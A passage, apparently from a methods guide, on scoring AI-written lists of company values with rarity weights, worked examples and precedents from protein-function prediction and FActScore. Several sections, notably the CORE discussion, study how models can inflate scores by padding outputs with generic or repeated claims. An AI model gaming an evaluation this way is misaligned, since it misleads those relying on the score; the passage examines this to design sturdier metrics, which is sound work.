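The derivation relies on assumptions that Binette and Steorts say usually fail in record linkage, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for company values. One assumption is that values occur independently. If two values each have a frequency of 5% and always occur together, matching both is worth 4.32 bits, but adding their surprisals gives 8.64. Limited list length also creates dependence, because an author with room for five values who writes integrity has only four places left. Binette and Steorts cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished poorly between people and made little difference when they distinguished well. By analogy, dependence may do the most harm where a comparison relies on a few common values.

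The derivation also takes p as known. Strictly, p is the rate at which the generic author names a value, and the value's prevalence on company websites can be far from that rate. For example, if the generic author gives every company the same list, which includes integrity but not frugality, then p is 1 for integrity and 0 for frugality, and a single match on frugality would rule that author out. This is another reason to estimate p by counting how often the same model names the value in its lists for other companies.

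Finally, the derivation assumes that every match is correct. A labeling error can make a wrong answer count as a match on a rare value and receive a large weight. *Literature Review Of Attribute Level And Structure Level Data Linkage Techniques* notes the same weakness in linkage weights, where simple data errors can give high weights to records that don't belong together and low weights to records that do.

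Missing data are easier to handle. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* gives a field that is blank in either record a weight of log 1, which is zero. Similarly, if the generated list includes frugality but a closed survey doesn't offer it as an option, the survey is no evidence for or against frugality, and the validator should leave it out of the score.

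### What a guess earns

It would be convenient if surprisal made guessing pointless, so that a generic author scored equally badly with any list. It doesn't. Suppose an author who knows nothing about the company names one value. The company has that value with probability p, and a match earns −log2 p bits, so the expected credit is

−p × log2 p

This is small for very common values, because a match earns little, and small for very rare ones, because a match hardly ever happens. It reaches its maximum of 0.53 bits where p is 1/e, or about 37%. The official counts, used here in place of employee reports, give:

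| Value | Prevalence | Credit for a match | Expected credit for a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 65% | 0.62 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Collaboration | 53% | 0.92 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Customer focus | 48% | 1.06 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Respect | 35% | 1.51 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A 5% value | 5% | 4.32 bits | 0.22 bits |
| A 1% value | 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.07 bits |

A generic list of the top four values earns 1.93 bits on average, while four guesses at values each held by 5% of companies earn 0.86. The generic list still scores about twice as high, but in an unweighted count it would score ten times as high (2.01 expected matches against 0.20). Someone trying to exploit the weights would drop integrity, because guessing any value held by between 15% and 65% of companies earns more on average. The resulting list of moderately common values, such as respect, would be hardly more specific to the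 company than the generic one.

Guessing raises the score because confirmed values add to it and unconfirmed ones subtract nothing. The likelihood ratio also subtracts for unconfirmed values. Suppose employees confirm 80% of the values that an informed author names, and confirm a generic author's guess with probability p, here the value's prevalence in employee reports. A confirmed value then adds log2(0.8 / p) and an unconfirmed one adds log2(0.2 / (1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 80%. On average, a generic guess at integrity loses 0.09 bits, a guess at respect loses 0.69 and a guess at a value with 1% prevalence loses 2.22. Common values are still the safest guesses, but none raises the score on average. However, the 80% is another assumption, and the penalty is heavy. An unconfirmed value with 5% prevalence loses 2.25 bits even if the company does hold it and the employees just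 didn't mention it.

### Weighting by 1/p

Another approach uses 1/p itself as the weight, without a logarithm. The expected score of a guess is then p × 1/p = 1 for every value, so an author who knows only the prevalences has no reason to prefer integrity to frugality.

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) derived this weight in *Peer Truth Serum* while studying how to pay people for honest reports on matters where nobody has the correct answer, such as product ratings. The organiser compares each person's report with somebody else's and pays only if the two agree. The payment is a constant divided by the share of earlier reports that gave the same answer. They call a scheme arbitrage-free if a person who has seen only those public shares expects the same payment whatever they report. They also prove that, under their assumptions, any payment for agreement that encourages helpful reports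 must be inversely proportional to the answer's public share.

They reject the alternative, a fixed payment for any agreement, as too demanding. This payment corresponds to counting every match as one, and it encourages honesty only if people think others will most likely report what they themselves observed. An unhappy customer of a popular product may well believe that most other customers are satisfied, and would then earn more by claiming to be satisfied too.

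An author with partial knowledge of a company is in the same position. Suppose some internal documents raise the probability that employees report frugality from 5% to 40%, while integrity stays at 65%. Under an unweighted count, integrity is the better value to name, so the author leaves out the one thing the documents revealed. With 1/p weights, frugality has an expected credit of 8 and integrity of 1. Surprisal also favours frugality, by 1.73 bits to 0.40, but it requires stronger evidence. An author choosing between frugality and a blind guess at respect should choose frugality once its probability exceeds about 12% under surprisal, compared with 5% under 1/p weights.

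A language model doesn't collect payments, so the argument about incentives applies less to the model than to whoever tunes the prompt or picks the best of several lists by their scores. The setting also differs because a company has several values at once, while in the scheme of Faltings and colleagues each person gives one answer and the public shares add up to 1. Guesses still get equal expected credit, because that result holds for each value separately, but the scheme's proofs about honest reporting don't automatically apply.

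The problem with a weight of 1/p is its variance, which is 1/p − 1 for a single guess. That is 0.54 for integrity, 19 for a 5% value and 99 for a 1% value. An author who makes four independent guesses at 1% values scores nothing about 96% of the time and at least 100 the rest of the time. Averaging over companies reduces the variance only slowly. Even with one such guess at each of 100 companies, the standard deviation of the average would be about 1, as large as the expected credit.

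With 1/p weights, one lucky match can also outweigh all the other matches on a list. A match on a 1% value earns 100, while matches on all of the top four values and on four 5% values together earn about 88. With surprisal, the single rare match earns 6.64 bits and the other eight earn 21.4. Adding 1/p weights doesn't fit the likelihood argument either. When h is 1, 1/p is the likelihood ratio of a match, and the ratios for independent values multiply. Surprisals add because they are the logarithms of those ratios.

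Errors in the table also affect 1/p weights more than surprisal. If a value that seemed to belong to one company in 100 turns out to belong to two, its 1/p weight falls from 100 to 50, while its surprisal falls from 6.64 to 5.64. Faltings and colleagues show how to keep payments within a fixed range by choosing the constant to suit the rarest answer. With 1% as the lowest prevalence, a match on the rarest value would earn 1 and a match on integrity about 0.015. This limits what an organiser has to pay but leaves the ratio between the two weights unchanged, so the rare match still dominates.

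### Variants of IDF

Plain IDF breaks down when nobody in the reference population has the value, because N/0 is undefined. A common repair is to add one to both counts. Soneson and Fontes (2018), in *A framework for list representation*, suggest this for lists of genes, which have a similar problem: a gene that turns up on almost any list reveals little about whether two particular lists are related. Given K reference lists, n of which contain the gene, their weight is

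log((K + 1) / (n + 1))

They offer it as one possibility but use equal weights in their own experiments, so they don't test whether it helps. With 100 reference lists, it lowers the weight of integrity from 0.62 bits to 0.61, that of a value on 5% of the lists from 4.32 to 4.07, and that of a value on only one list from 6.64 to 5.66. A value on none of the lists gets 6.66 bits, and a value on all of them still gets 0.

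The previous section recommends leaving the tested company out of the count. In its example, a value at one of the 49 other companies had a surprisal of 5.6 bits. Adding one lowers this to 4.6, exactly what the validator would have got by leaving the tested company in. The two steps are still compatible, because adding one lowers the weight of every value by the same rule, whether or not the tested company has it. But the validator doesn't need to discount the weights further to account for the company's own report being missing from the table.

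A newer variant reduces the weight of common items further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSight*, worked on retrieving "skills", written instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Many of these documents share the same stock descriptions of inputs, conditions and usage. Instructions for resizing an image and for cropping one, for example, look much alike, and a search can return the wrong one because the boilerplate matches. For each word, they multiply the IDF by a second factor:

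weight = IDF × (1 − p)^β

With β at 0, this is ordinary IDF. They set β to 1, which takes 65% off the weight of an item as common as integrity and 5% off that of an item with a frequency of 5%. Applying this discount to surprisal gives integrity 0.22 bits and respect 0.98. The discount also lowers the expected credit for guessing the generic list of the top four to 0.98 bits, not far above the 0.82 for four guesses at 5% values.

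The evidence for this factor is indirect. Adding the whole word-matching component to a standard retriever raised the share of correct skills among the top ten results from 66% to 80% on one benchmark. That component also discards the most generic words before it weights the rest, so the factor may not account for all of the gain.

The published version of IDF also adds 1 after the logarithm, which flattens the weights. With 700 companies and natural logarithms, it gives a value shared by 5% of companies only 2.8 times the weight of integrity, compared with 7.0 times under plain surprisal. Multiplying by 1 − p raises the ratio to 7.5, so in the published formula this factor mostly restores the contrast that the added 1 removed. A validator who copies only the IDF part would get much flatter weights than intended, and the relative weights would depend on the base of the logarithm.

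The weights compare as follows for a reference population of 100:

| Prevalence | Surprisal | Adding one to both counts | Surprisal × (1 − p) | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 35% | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 4.32 | 4.07 | 4.11 | 20 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 5.66 | 6.58 | 100 |

For most value lists, surprisal with one added to both counts is a sensible default. It hardly differs from plain surprisal in a large table, and it prevents extreme weights in a small one. For example, among 15 companies in one industry, a value that none of them has gets 4 bits instead of infinity, and a value that one of them has gets 3 bits instead of 3.9.

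The factor (1 − p)^β makes sense if the validator wants common values to count for almost nothing, perhaps because the aim is only to detect boilerplate. Unlike surprisal, it has no derivation from evidence, and β is a free choice, so the validator should fix it before seeing any scores. Weights of 1/p suit a contest between prompts or vendors, where somebody might tailor lists to the scoring rule, provided that the contest covers several hundred companies and the table has no very rare values. The full likelihood ratio, with its penalties for omissions, is the most direct way to test whether the author of one list knew anything about the company, but it requires assuming a value for h.

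## Computing the weighted score

Once every value has a weight, the measures from the unweighted comparison need only one change: the validator adds up weights instead of counting values. Let M be the total weight of the matched values, R the total weight of the reported values and G the total weight of the generated list. Then:

- Weighted recall = M / R
- Weighted precision = M / G
- Weighted F-score = 2M / (R + G)
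- Weighted Jaccard overlap = M / (R + G − M)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two. All four measures run from 0 to 1, and they equal the ordinary versions if every weight is 1.

Biologists have used these formulas for years to judge programs that predict what a protein does. These programs pick terms from a standard vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, and some of the terms are very common. In the data Clark and Radivojac (2013) used for *Information-theoretic evaluation of predicted ontological annotations*, the term "binding" applied to 72% of proteins. They therefore defined weighted precision and recall, in which a correct prediction of "binding" counts for very little. In legal research, *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (Novotna and Harasta, 2025) used weighted Jaccard overlap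 with IDF weights to compare the keywords of Czech Constitutional Court decisions.

### A worked example

Employees at a company report integrity, collaboration, respect, candour and frugality. A model writes List A, containing integrity, collaboration, respect, customer focus and innovation. The prevalences of the four most common values come from the 2020 study in MIT Sloan Management Review. They measure how often companies officially list each value, and are again used in place of how often employees report it. The other three prevalences are invented.

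| Value | Prevalence | Weight | Employees report it | On List A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 65% | 0.62 bits | yes | yes |
| Collaboration | 53% | 0.92 bits | yes | yes |
| Respect | 35% | 1.51 bits | yes | yes |
| Customer focus | 48% | 1.06 bits | no | yes |
| Innovation | 30% (invented) | 1.74 bits | no | yes |
| Candour | 5% (invented) | 4.32 bits | yes | no |
| Frugality | 2% (invented) | 5.64 bits | yes | no |

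The three matches have a total weight of 3.05 bits, the five reported values 13.02 and List A 5.85 (all from unrounded weights). The scores are:

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3.05/13.02 = 0.23 |
| Precision | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3.05/5.85 = 0.52 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Jaccard overlap | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3.05/15.81 = 0.19 |

List A recovers most of the values employees report but less than a quarter of their total weight, because the two values it misses account for 9.97 of the 13.02 bits. Frugality alone accounts for 43%, so the result depends heavily on that one value. Weighting lowers precision much less, because the unconfirmed values, customer focus and innovation, are on average only a little rarer than the three confirmed ones.

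Both the unweighted and weighted scores are worth reporting, as Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do for a protein model's F-score in *Beyond Static Structures*. When they gave the model structural data from the wrong protein, the unweighted F-score fell by about a third, from 0.62 to 0.42, while the weighted one fell by about half, from 0.53 to 0.25. By analogy, a weighted score should fall more sharply when a list describes the wrong company, though nobody has tried this with company values.

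There is no general standard for a good weighted score. Novotna and Harasta counted two court decisions as similar at a weighted Jaccard overlap of 0.20, or 0.28 for a stricter test. They chose these cut-offs after looking at the distribution of scores in their own data, so the cut-offs don't transfer to company values. They also found that court staff had assigned keywords inconsistently over the years, which reduced the measured overlap between similar decisions. They therefore treated the scores as lower bounds but still trusted the differences between search methods. If the labels for company values are similarly noisy, the difference between two lists' scores for the same company is probably more reliable than either score alone.

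### What each measure penalises

Weighted recall falls most when the list misses a rare value. A list that includes every reported value except integrity would have a weighted recall of 0.95, while one that misses only frugality would have 0.57. Unweighted recall would be 0.80 in both cases.

Weighted precision falls most when a list includes a rare value that employees don't report. If List A had humour instead of innovation, and employees didn't report humour, weighted precision would drop from 0.52 to 0.31, using an invented prevalence of 2% for humour. Unweighted precision would stay at 0.60.

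Weighted precision discourages speculative guesses. Adding a value raises a list's expected weighted precision only if the chance that employees confirm the value exceeds the list's current weighted precision, which is 52% for List A. This threshold is the same for common and rare values, but a wrong guess lowers the score more when the value is rare. Adding a blind guess at a 2% value would lower List A's expected weighted precision to 0.28, while unweighted precision would fall only to 0.50.

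The F-score is more lenient. If R is fixed, adding a value raises the expected weighted F-score whenever that value's chance of confirmation exceeds half the current score, which is 16% for List A. A blind guess at a value held by 2% of companies would still lower the expected score, but a guess at one held by 25% would raise it from 0.32 to 0.34. Padding a low-scoring list with moderately common values can therefore raise its score. Fixing the length of the list in advance prevents this.

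The F-score and Jaccard overlap both fall when a list misses values or includes unconfirmed ones. If J is the Jaccard overlap, the F-score equals 2J / (1 + J), so the two always rank lists for the same company in the same order, and reporting both adds little.

Bloodgood and Strauss, in their work on searching old translations, used a formula that allows other balances between the two kinds of error. Applied to values, it is:

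score = M / (Z × R + (1 − Z) × G)

The score is weighted recall when Z is 1, weighted precision when Z is 0, and the weighted F-score when Z is 0.5. Bloodgood and Strauss mostly used 0.75, reasoning that a useful match helps a translator more than some extra text hurts. List A would score 0.27 at that setting. Favouring recall seems less justified for an AI assistant's instructions, because an assistant might act on a value that employees don't recognise, so a Z of 0.5 or lower is probably more suitable.

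Without the division, the score would be M alone, which does not penalise wrong guesses, so a model could maximise it by listing every value it can think of. For List A, M is 3.05 bits. *Benchmarking Declarative Approximate Selection Predicates* (2009), which compares ways of matching text strings, defines this raw sum as WeightedMatch. Weighted recall has the same weakness, because for a given company it is M divided by a constant. In *PANDA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) saw a similar effect with another unpenalised score, the similarity of the closest pair among a protein's predicted and true functions, which rose as they counted more of the program's predictions.

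The raw sum is still useful for finding the average weight of a match. List A's three matches average 1.02 bits, compared with 4.98 for the two values it misses. Novotna and Harasta report both the raw sum and the number of shared keywords for each search method. Their figures give an average weight of about 3.5 for the best method and 3.0 for the worst, so the best method found more shared keywords, and they were rarer on average.

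A ratio also doesn't show how much information is involved, so Clark and Radivojac measure errors in bits. Remaining uncertainty is the total weight of the missed values, 9.97 bits for List A. Misinformation is the total weight of the unconfirmed values, 2.80 bits. Their distance measure is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two totals, which is 10.35 for List A. An empty list would have a distance of 13.02, so List A is better than nothing by this measure. Adding one unconfirmed 2% value to List A would raise its distance to 13.06, slightly worse than the empty list's.

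A generic answer can score better than a specific one even when errors are measured in bits. Clark and Radivojac compared a predictor that gave every protein the same answer, based only on how common each function was, with a method that copied functions from proteins with similar sequences. The generic predictor had the smaller distance in two of the three categories of function (29.00 against 29.89, and 8.79 against 9.08, where lower is better). A validator therefore needs to score a generic list for the same company before deciding that a model's score is good.

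### Partial matches

Suppose the model had written "openness" where employees reported candour. The simplest approach is to count these as a match only if the label scheme merges them. If openness has a prevalence of 12%, candour 5% and at least one of them 15% (all invented figures), the merged label has a weight of 2.74 bits. That weight is used as the credit for the match and as the label's weight in both lists. If the scheme keeps the labels separate, the pair gets no credit.

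A middle course is to treat openness as a broader category that includes candour. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, which evaluates AI-generated entries for scientific vocabularies, an answer that is correct but too broad earns its own weight divided by the weight of the expected answer, and the rest counts as a miss. Openness would earn 2.74/4.32, or 63% of a match, with 2.74 bits counted as matched and 1.58 bits as missed. The rule works only where one value includes the other, and people may dispute that openness includes candour.

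Graded similarity covers more cases. Human raters or a language model score each pair of values from 0 to 1, and a match earns that fraction of a weight. But the two values can have different weights, so the result depends on which one is used. Suppose employees report candour and the model writes honesty, a near-synonym of integrity that it could put on almost any company's list. Suppose also that honesty has a prevalence of 30% (again invented), which gives it a weight of 1.74 bits, and that its similarity to candour is 0.8. With candour's weight, the match earns 0.8 × 4.32 = 3.46 bits. That is more than List A gets for three exact matches, and about twice what honesty would earn if employees had reported honesty itself.

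Using the smaller of the two weights fixes this. Honesty then scores 0.8 × 1.74 = 1.39 bits, and no common value can score higher for a partial match than for an exact one. Each value should also match only once. Otherwise, integrity on the generated list could match integrity in the employees' reports and also get partial credit for matching candour.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared topic can make different ideas look alike in a language model's similarity scores. The names of company values all share a topic, so these scores need a high cut-off.

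Partial credit also tends to raise all scores. Clark and Radivojac (2013, *Supplementary Materials*) recalculated their unweighted F-scores by pairing each term with the most similar term on the other side, and every score rose. For biological processes, the generic predictor gained the most, rising from 0.33 to 0.47, while the two methods that used the protein's sequence each rose from 0.49 to 0.54. In the other two categories, the method that copied functions from similar proteins gained the most. Since partial credit can favour generic answers, it seems best to use exact matches under the label scheme for the main score and partial credit as a check.

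### Values that go together

Adding up surprisals gives too much credit for values that tend to occur together, as integrity and honesty probably do. A model that has already matched integrity deserves less credit for matching honesty as well. The second match should earn only

−log2 P(honesty | integrity)

where P(honesty | integrity) is the share of companies with honesty among those that have integrity.

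In an invented reference population of 100 companies, integrity appears at 65, honesty at 30 and both at 26. Separately, integrity has a weight of 0.62 bits and honesty 1.74 bits. But honesty appears at 26 of the 65 companies with integrity, or 40%, so it adds only 1.32 bits once integrity is counted. The pair's weight is therefore 0.62 + 1.32 = 1.94 bits, rather than the 2.36 bits from adding the separate weights. This total equals the surprisal of finding both values at one company, −log2 0.26, so it is the same whichever value is counted first.

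The correction is small here because integrity is so common. Even if every company with honesty also had integrity, the correction would be only 0.62 bits, integrity's full weight. The correction can be much larger for related rare values. If frugality and cost discipline each appear at 20 of 1,000 companies, and both appear at 15, their separate weights add up to 11.29 bits. The second value should add only 0.42 bits to the first, for a total of 6.06 bits.

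Clark and Radivojac's weights correct for overlap between terms. In the Gene Ontology, a specific term always implies the broader terms above it, so they base each term's weight on its probability given those broader terms. Company values have no such fixed order, since a company can list honesty without integrity. If employees report both and the model names only honesty, the model's credit depends on which of the two values gets the reduced weight.

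One way around this is to weight related values as a set. The set's weight is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of companies that have all of its values. If employees report integrity and honesty, the weight of that set, R, is 1.94 bits. A model that names only honesty gets 1.74 bits, for a recall of 0.89, and one that names only integrity gets 0.62 bits, for a recall of 0.32. Honesty accounts for most of the weight because it is rarer and because most companies with honesty also have integrity. The validator then adds the weights of separate sets as before.

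These joint counts need a lot of data. In a population of 700, two independent values that each have a prevalence of 5% would occur together at fewer than two companies on average, which is too few to show whether they are related. The 62 values in the 2020 study also form 1,891 pairs, some of which would look related by chance. It is safer to correct only for pairs that are obviously close in meaning, and to choose them before scoring. If two values almost always occur together, merging their labels is simpler.

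### Using employee shares

So far, we have treated each value as something a company either has or doesn't have. A survey usually gives the share of employees who name each value, and a yes-or-no cut-off discards that information. With a cut-off of 10%, a value that 11% of employees name counts fully, and one that 9% name doesn't count at all.

Weighted recall can account for the shares by multiplying each value's weight by the share of employees who name it. Suppose 60% name integrity, 50% collaboration, 30% respect, 40% candour, 25% frugality, 8% customer focus and 5% innovation. The five values on List A contribute 1.46 of the 4.60 bits, for a recall of 0.32. This is higher than the earlier 0.23, mainly because only a quarter of employees name frugality, so missing it lowers recall less.

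The same method gives a precision of 1.46/5.85, or 0.25. This is the average share of employees who name a listed value, with rarer values counting more. It reaches 1 only if every employee names every value on the list, so it can't be compared with the yes-or-no precision of 0.52. Weighted precision can be used to compare lists for one company under the same survey.

The AI-generated values can also have shares if the validator runs the same prompt many times and records how often each value appears. *STRAPSim* (2025), which compares the holdings of investment funds, describes a form of Jaccard overlap for such data. It takes the smaller and larger of the two shares for each item, then divides the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. For company values, each share would also be multiplied by the value's rarity weight. If the model lists frugality in 20% of runs and 25%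 of employees name it, frugality adds 0.20 × 5.64 = 1.13 bits to the numerator and 0.25 × 5.64 = 1.41 bits to the denominator.

The share of runs that list a value isn't quite the same thing as the share of employees who name it. A model that lists integrity in every run loses some credit if only 60% of employees name it, even though integrity may belong on the list. Comparing shares suits a test of whether the model gives each value the right emphasis. Yes-or-no matching is easier to interpret when testing whether the values belong on the list at all.

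### Averaging over organisations

A validation that covers many companies needs an overall score, and there are two common ways to get one. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each company and then takes the mean. Micro-averaging pools the weights of all companies and calculates one score from the totals. *CAFA-evaluator* (Piovesan, Zago and colleagues, 2024) presents software that scores protein predictions and offers both methods.

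Averaging weighted recall across companies and pooling the weights can give very different results. Suppose employees at a second company report only integrity, collaboration and customer focus, which together weigh 2.60 bits, and the model lists exactly those. Its weighted recall is 1 at the second company and 0.23 at the first, so the mean is 0.62. Pooling gives (3.05 + 2.60) / (13.02 + 2.60), or 0.36, which is lower because the first company has five times as much weight to recover.

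Pooled recall equals the average of the companies' recalls weighted by R. Clark and Radivojac recommend this weighting for proteins because those with only common terms on record are often incompletely studied. A company whose employees report only common values may likewise have been surveyed superficially, or it may just be an ordinary company. Macro-averaging seems the better default, since an employer wants to know how well the method works for a typical company. Pooled recall measures how much of the distinctive information the model recovers overall, but a few companies with very rare values can dominate it.

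The averages also depend on how the validator scores a company when the model returns no list, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the company. Precision is then undefined (0/0). Liang and colleagues average precision only over the cases with a prediction and recall over all cases, as does the software of Piovesan and colleagues by default. This way, a model that returns lists for only 20 of 100 companies, with a precision of 0.80 for each, has an average precision of 0.80. Counting the missing lists as zero would lower it to 0.16. Either figure is defensible as long as the validator also reports how many companies got no list.

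## How weighting changes the verdict

Suppose a second model writes List B for the same company: integrity, frugality, customer focus, innovation and excellence. Excellence has an invented prevalence of 25%, which gives it a weight of 2 bits. Employees still report integrity, collaboration, respect, candour and frugality, so List B has only two matches, integrity and frugality. The two lists compare as follows:

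| Measure | List A, unweighted | List B, unweighted | List A, weighted | List B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

List A contains three of the five values employees reported and List B contains two, so unweighted recall favours List A. An employee who read both lists would recognise more of List A.

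Weighted recall favours List B because of frugality. Both lists include integrity, so the difference depends on frugality (5.64 bits) against collaboration and respect together (2.43 bits). List B would still lead if frugality were more common, as long as fewer than about 18.5% of companies had it. That is the share that would have both collaboration and respect if the two were independent (0.53 × 0.35).

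Employees confirm a little over half of each list's weight, so the lists are close on weighted precision, at 0.57 for List B and 0.52 for List A. List B's confirmed values weigh more than List A's, but so do its unconfirmed values. Customer focus, innovation and excellence total 4.80 bits, compared with 2.80 for List A's two unconfirmed values. List B leads on this measure only if the prevalence of frugality is below about 4%.

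List A is also the generic list for this example, because it consists of the five most common values. Someone who knew how common each value was but nothing about the company would have written the same list. The model's output may still reflect information about the company, but an unweighted score of 0.60 is no evidence that it does.

The likelihood ratio supports a less confident verdict on List B. If an informed author names 80% of the reported values, the odds are about 5.5 to 1 that a generic author wrote List A, but only 1.4 to 1 that an informed author wrote List B, because someone who knew the company that well should have named collaboration, respect and candour. If an informed author names only 40%, the odds are about 5 to 1 for List A and 9 to 1 for List B. The evidence that an informed author wrote List B also depends on a single match, which could be luck or a labelling error.

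### Reading the two scores together

No general cut-off separates high scores from low ones. In the table below, unweighted recall is high if it is at least 0.50, and weighted recall is high if it clearly exceeds the generic list's score of 0.23 at this company. Lists C and D are also invented examples.

| Unweighted recall | Weighted recall | Example | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.80) | High (0.88) | List C: integrity, collaboration, candour, frugality, innovation | The list covers most of what employees report, including what is unusual about the company |
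| High (0.60) | Low (0.23) | List A | The list mostly fits the company but would fit many others too |
| Low (0.40) | High (0.48) | List B | The list has something specific to the company but misses much of what employees report |
| Low (0.20) | Low (0.05) | List D: integrity, customer focus, innovation, excellence, safety | The list does not match what employees report, and the reason needs checking |

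A list like C is the best result, but it isn't possible at every company. If employees report only integrity, collaboration and customer focus, the generic list already has a weighted recall of 1, the maximum, and the scores can't distinguish a model that knows the company well from one that doesn't know it at all. It helps to report the total weight of the matches too, which is 11.50 bits for List C and would be only 2.60 bits for a perfect list at this ordinary company.

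Employees confirmed all three matched values in List A, so the problem with a result like this is that the less common values are missing. The next step might be to give the model internal documents and try again. A model with information about the company's frugality might still have left it out if the prompt asked for the most important values, so the omission doesn't prove that the model lacked the information.

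With a list like B, the validator should first check that the rare match is real. If it is, the rest of the list is fairly easy to repair, because anybody can suggest adding collaboration and respect and then ask employees about them, while frugality is harder to guess.

When both scores are low, the list may be wrong, but there may also be a problem with the labels or the survey. For example, a good list can lose several matches if the label scheme separates teamwork from collaboration. One check is to split the employees randomly into two halves and score one half's reported values against the other's. If the two halves agree poorly, no generated list could have scored well.

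### Stating the obvious in biographies

The closest precedent with language models is *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It studies FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. A text can score well by stating the obvious. For example, a biography consisting of "Joe Biden is a human" repeated ten times would get a perfect score.

To find out how far a model could exploit this, the researchers wrote uninformative and repetitive biographies of five people and had a language model write more in the same style. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the results. The uninformative biographies contain statements such as "the footballer exists", "he can move" and "he has some reputation".

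Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before FActScore checks them. It starts with nine "bleached" claims that are true of almost anyone with a biography, for example that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. Each claim in the text then gets a weight equal to its surprisal given the bleached claims:

weight = −log P(claim | bleached claims)

The researchers trained a model to estimate how likely one sentence is to be true given another, and used the bleached claim that made the new claim most likely. They could not get this probability by counting, partly because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that somebody breathes. Employees may not mention integrity for a similar reason.

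CORE then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. If a text includes the claims that Michael Collins was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, CORE should keep only the second. Claims that follow from a bleached claim get a slightly negative weight, so CORE drops them too. Finally, FActScore checks the remaining claims.

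| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Mistral) | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative (Mistral) | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive (Mistral) | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| Uninformative (GPT-2) | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| Repetitive (GPT-2) | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Mistral's uninformative biographies score 29 percentage points higher than its normal ones without CORE, but 13 points lower with it. CORE lowers the normal biographies' score by only 4.4 points, so the filter mostly affects the texts it should. Without the filter, even GPT-2 could outscore Mistral's normal biographies by writing platitudes, but almost nothing in them both passed the filter and was true.

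Adding CORE reversed the order of normal and uninformative Mistral texts in all six comparisons, three using different versions of the measure on biographies and three on cultural, geographic and medical topics. Some differences were small. Uninformative text led by only 0.2 points on medical questions without CORE, and it trailed by only 4.7 points with CORE on biographies split into finer claims.

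In another test, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in normal biographies false and then added uninformative sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did on CORE. Padding a list of values with integrity and respect could hide a model's mistakes in much the same way.

These reversals reflect the whole CORE filter, which removes repeated claims and claims implied by others as well as weighting the rest. Even the uninformative biographies contain repeated claims, and one of the handwritten examples states twice that the person exists. The comparison applies the removal and the weighting together, so the weights' share of the effect is unknown.

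CORE also uses its weights differently, to select which claims FActScore checks, and each selected claim counts as one. Rarity weighting keeps integrity in the comparison but counts it for less. That suits company values better, because the bleached claims are true of practically everyone, whereas 35% of companies with official values don't list integrity.

### Why broad labels are easy to predict

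Protein researchers have dealt with generic answers for longer. In the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring contest, teams predict which Gene Ontology terms biologists will later assign to a protein. A specific term implies the broader ones above it, so every protein with a term in a category also has that category's root term, such as "molecular function". Predicting the root is therefore always correct for these proteins.

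In *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) examined how this affected scores in the first contest. Predicting only the root earned 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recall was tolerable because the proteins averaged only 7.3 terms each.

They also scored a baseline that gave every protein the same terms, ranked by how common they were. It outscored BLAST, a standard tool used here to copy terms from the most similar known protein, by 0.52 to 0.44 for molecular functions and by 0.31 to 0.19 for biological processes. Of the 18 methods they compared, only six beat the baseline for molecular functions and only three for biological processes.

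Gillis and Pavlidis blamed the score rather than the methods. When they took each biological process and asked which proteins were involved in it, BLAST was the best single method. The baseline could do no better than chance, because it ranks all proteins equally. (The equivalent for company values is to compare a list with what other companies' employees report.)

The other remedy is to weight the terms. The usual weight is the one that Clark and Radivojac used, known as information accretion:

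information accretion = −log2 P(term | its parent terms)

If 10% of the proteins with all of a term's parents also have the term, the term adds 3.32 bits. Counting honesty at 1.32 bits once integrity is on the list makes the same correction. Root terms add nothing, and *AltereGO* (Amburn, Stempel and colleagues, 2026) sets their weight to zero.

*The evolutionary signal in metagenome phyletic profiles predicts many gene functions* (Vidulin, Šmuc and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why rare terms deserve more credit. Predictions that are right half the time are 128 times better than random guessing if the term has a surprisal of 8 bits, but only 8 times better if it has 4. The same reasoning applies to company values. If frugality has a prevalence of 2%, a model that is right half the time when it mentions frugality does 25 times better than guessing. A model that is always right when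 it mentions integrity does only 1.5 times better, because integrity is much more common.

Armah-Sekum, Szedmak and Rousu (2024), in *Protein function prediction through multi-view multi-label latent tensor reconstruction*, tested several methods with and without such weights. Their own method, GO-LTR, combines information about a protein's sequence, its family and the proteins it interacts with. They kept similar proteins out of the test set, so that a method could not succeed just by recognising a near-copy. These are the F-scores for GO-LTR, BLAST and a baseline that uses only how common each term is:

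| Method | Molecular function, unweighted | Molecular function, weighted | Location in the cell, unweighted | Location in the cell, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-LTR | 0.682 | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.573 |
| BLAST | 0.545 | 0.443 | 0.578 | 0.380 |
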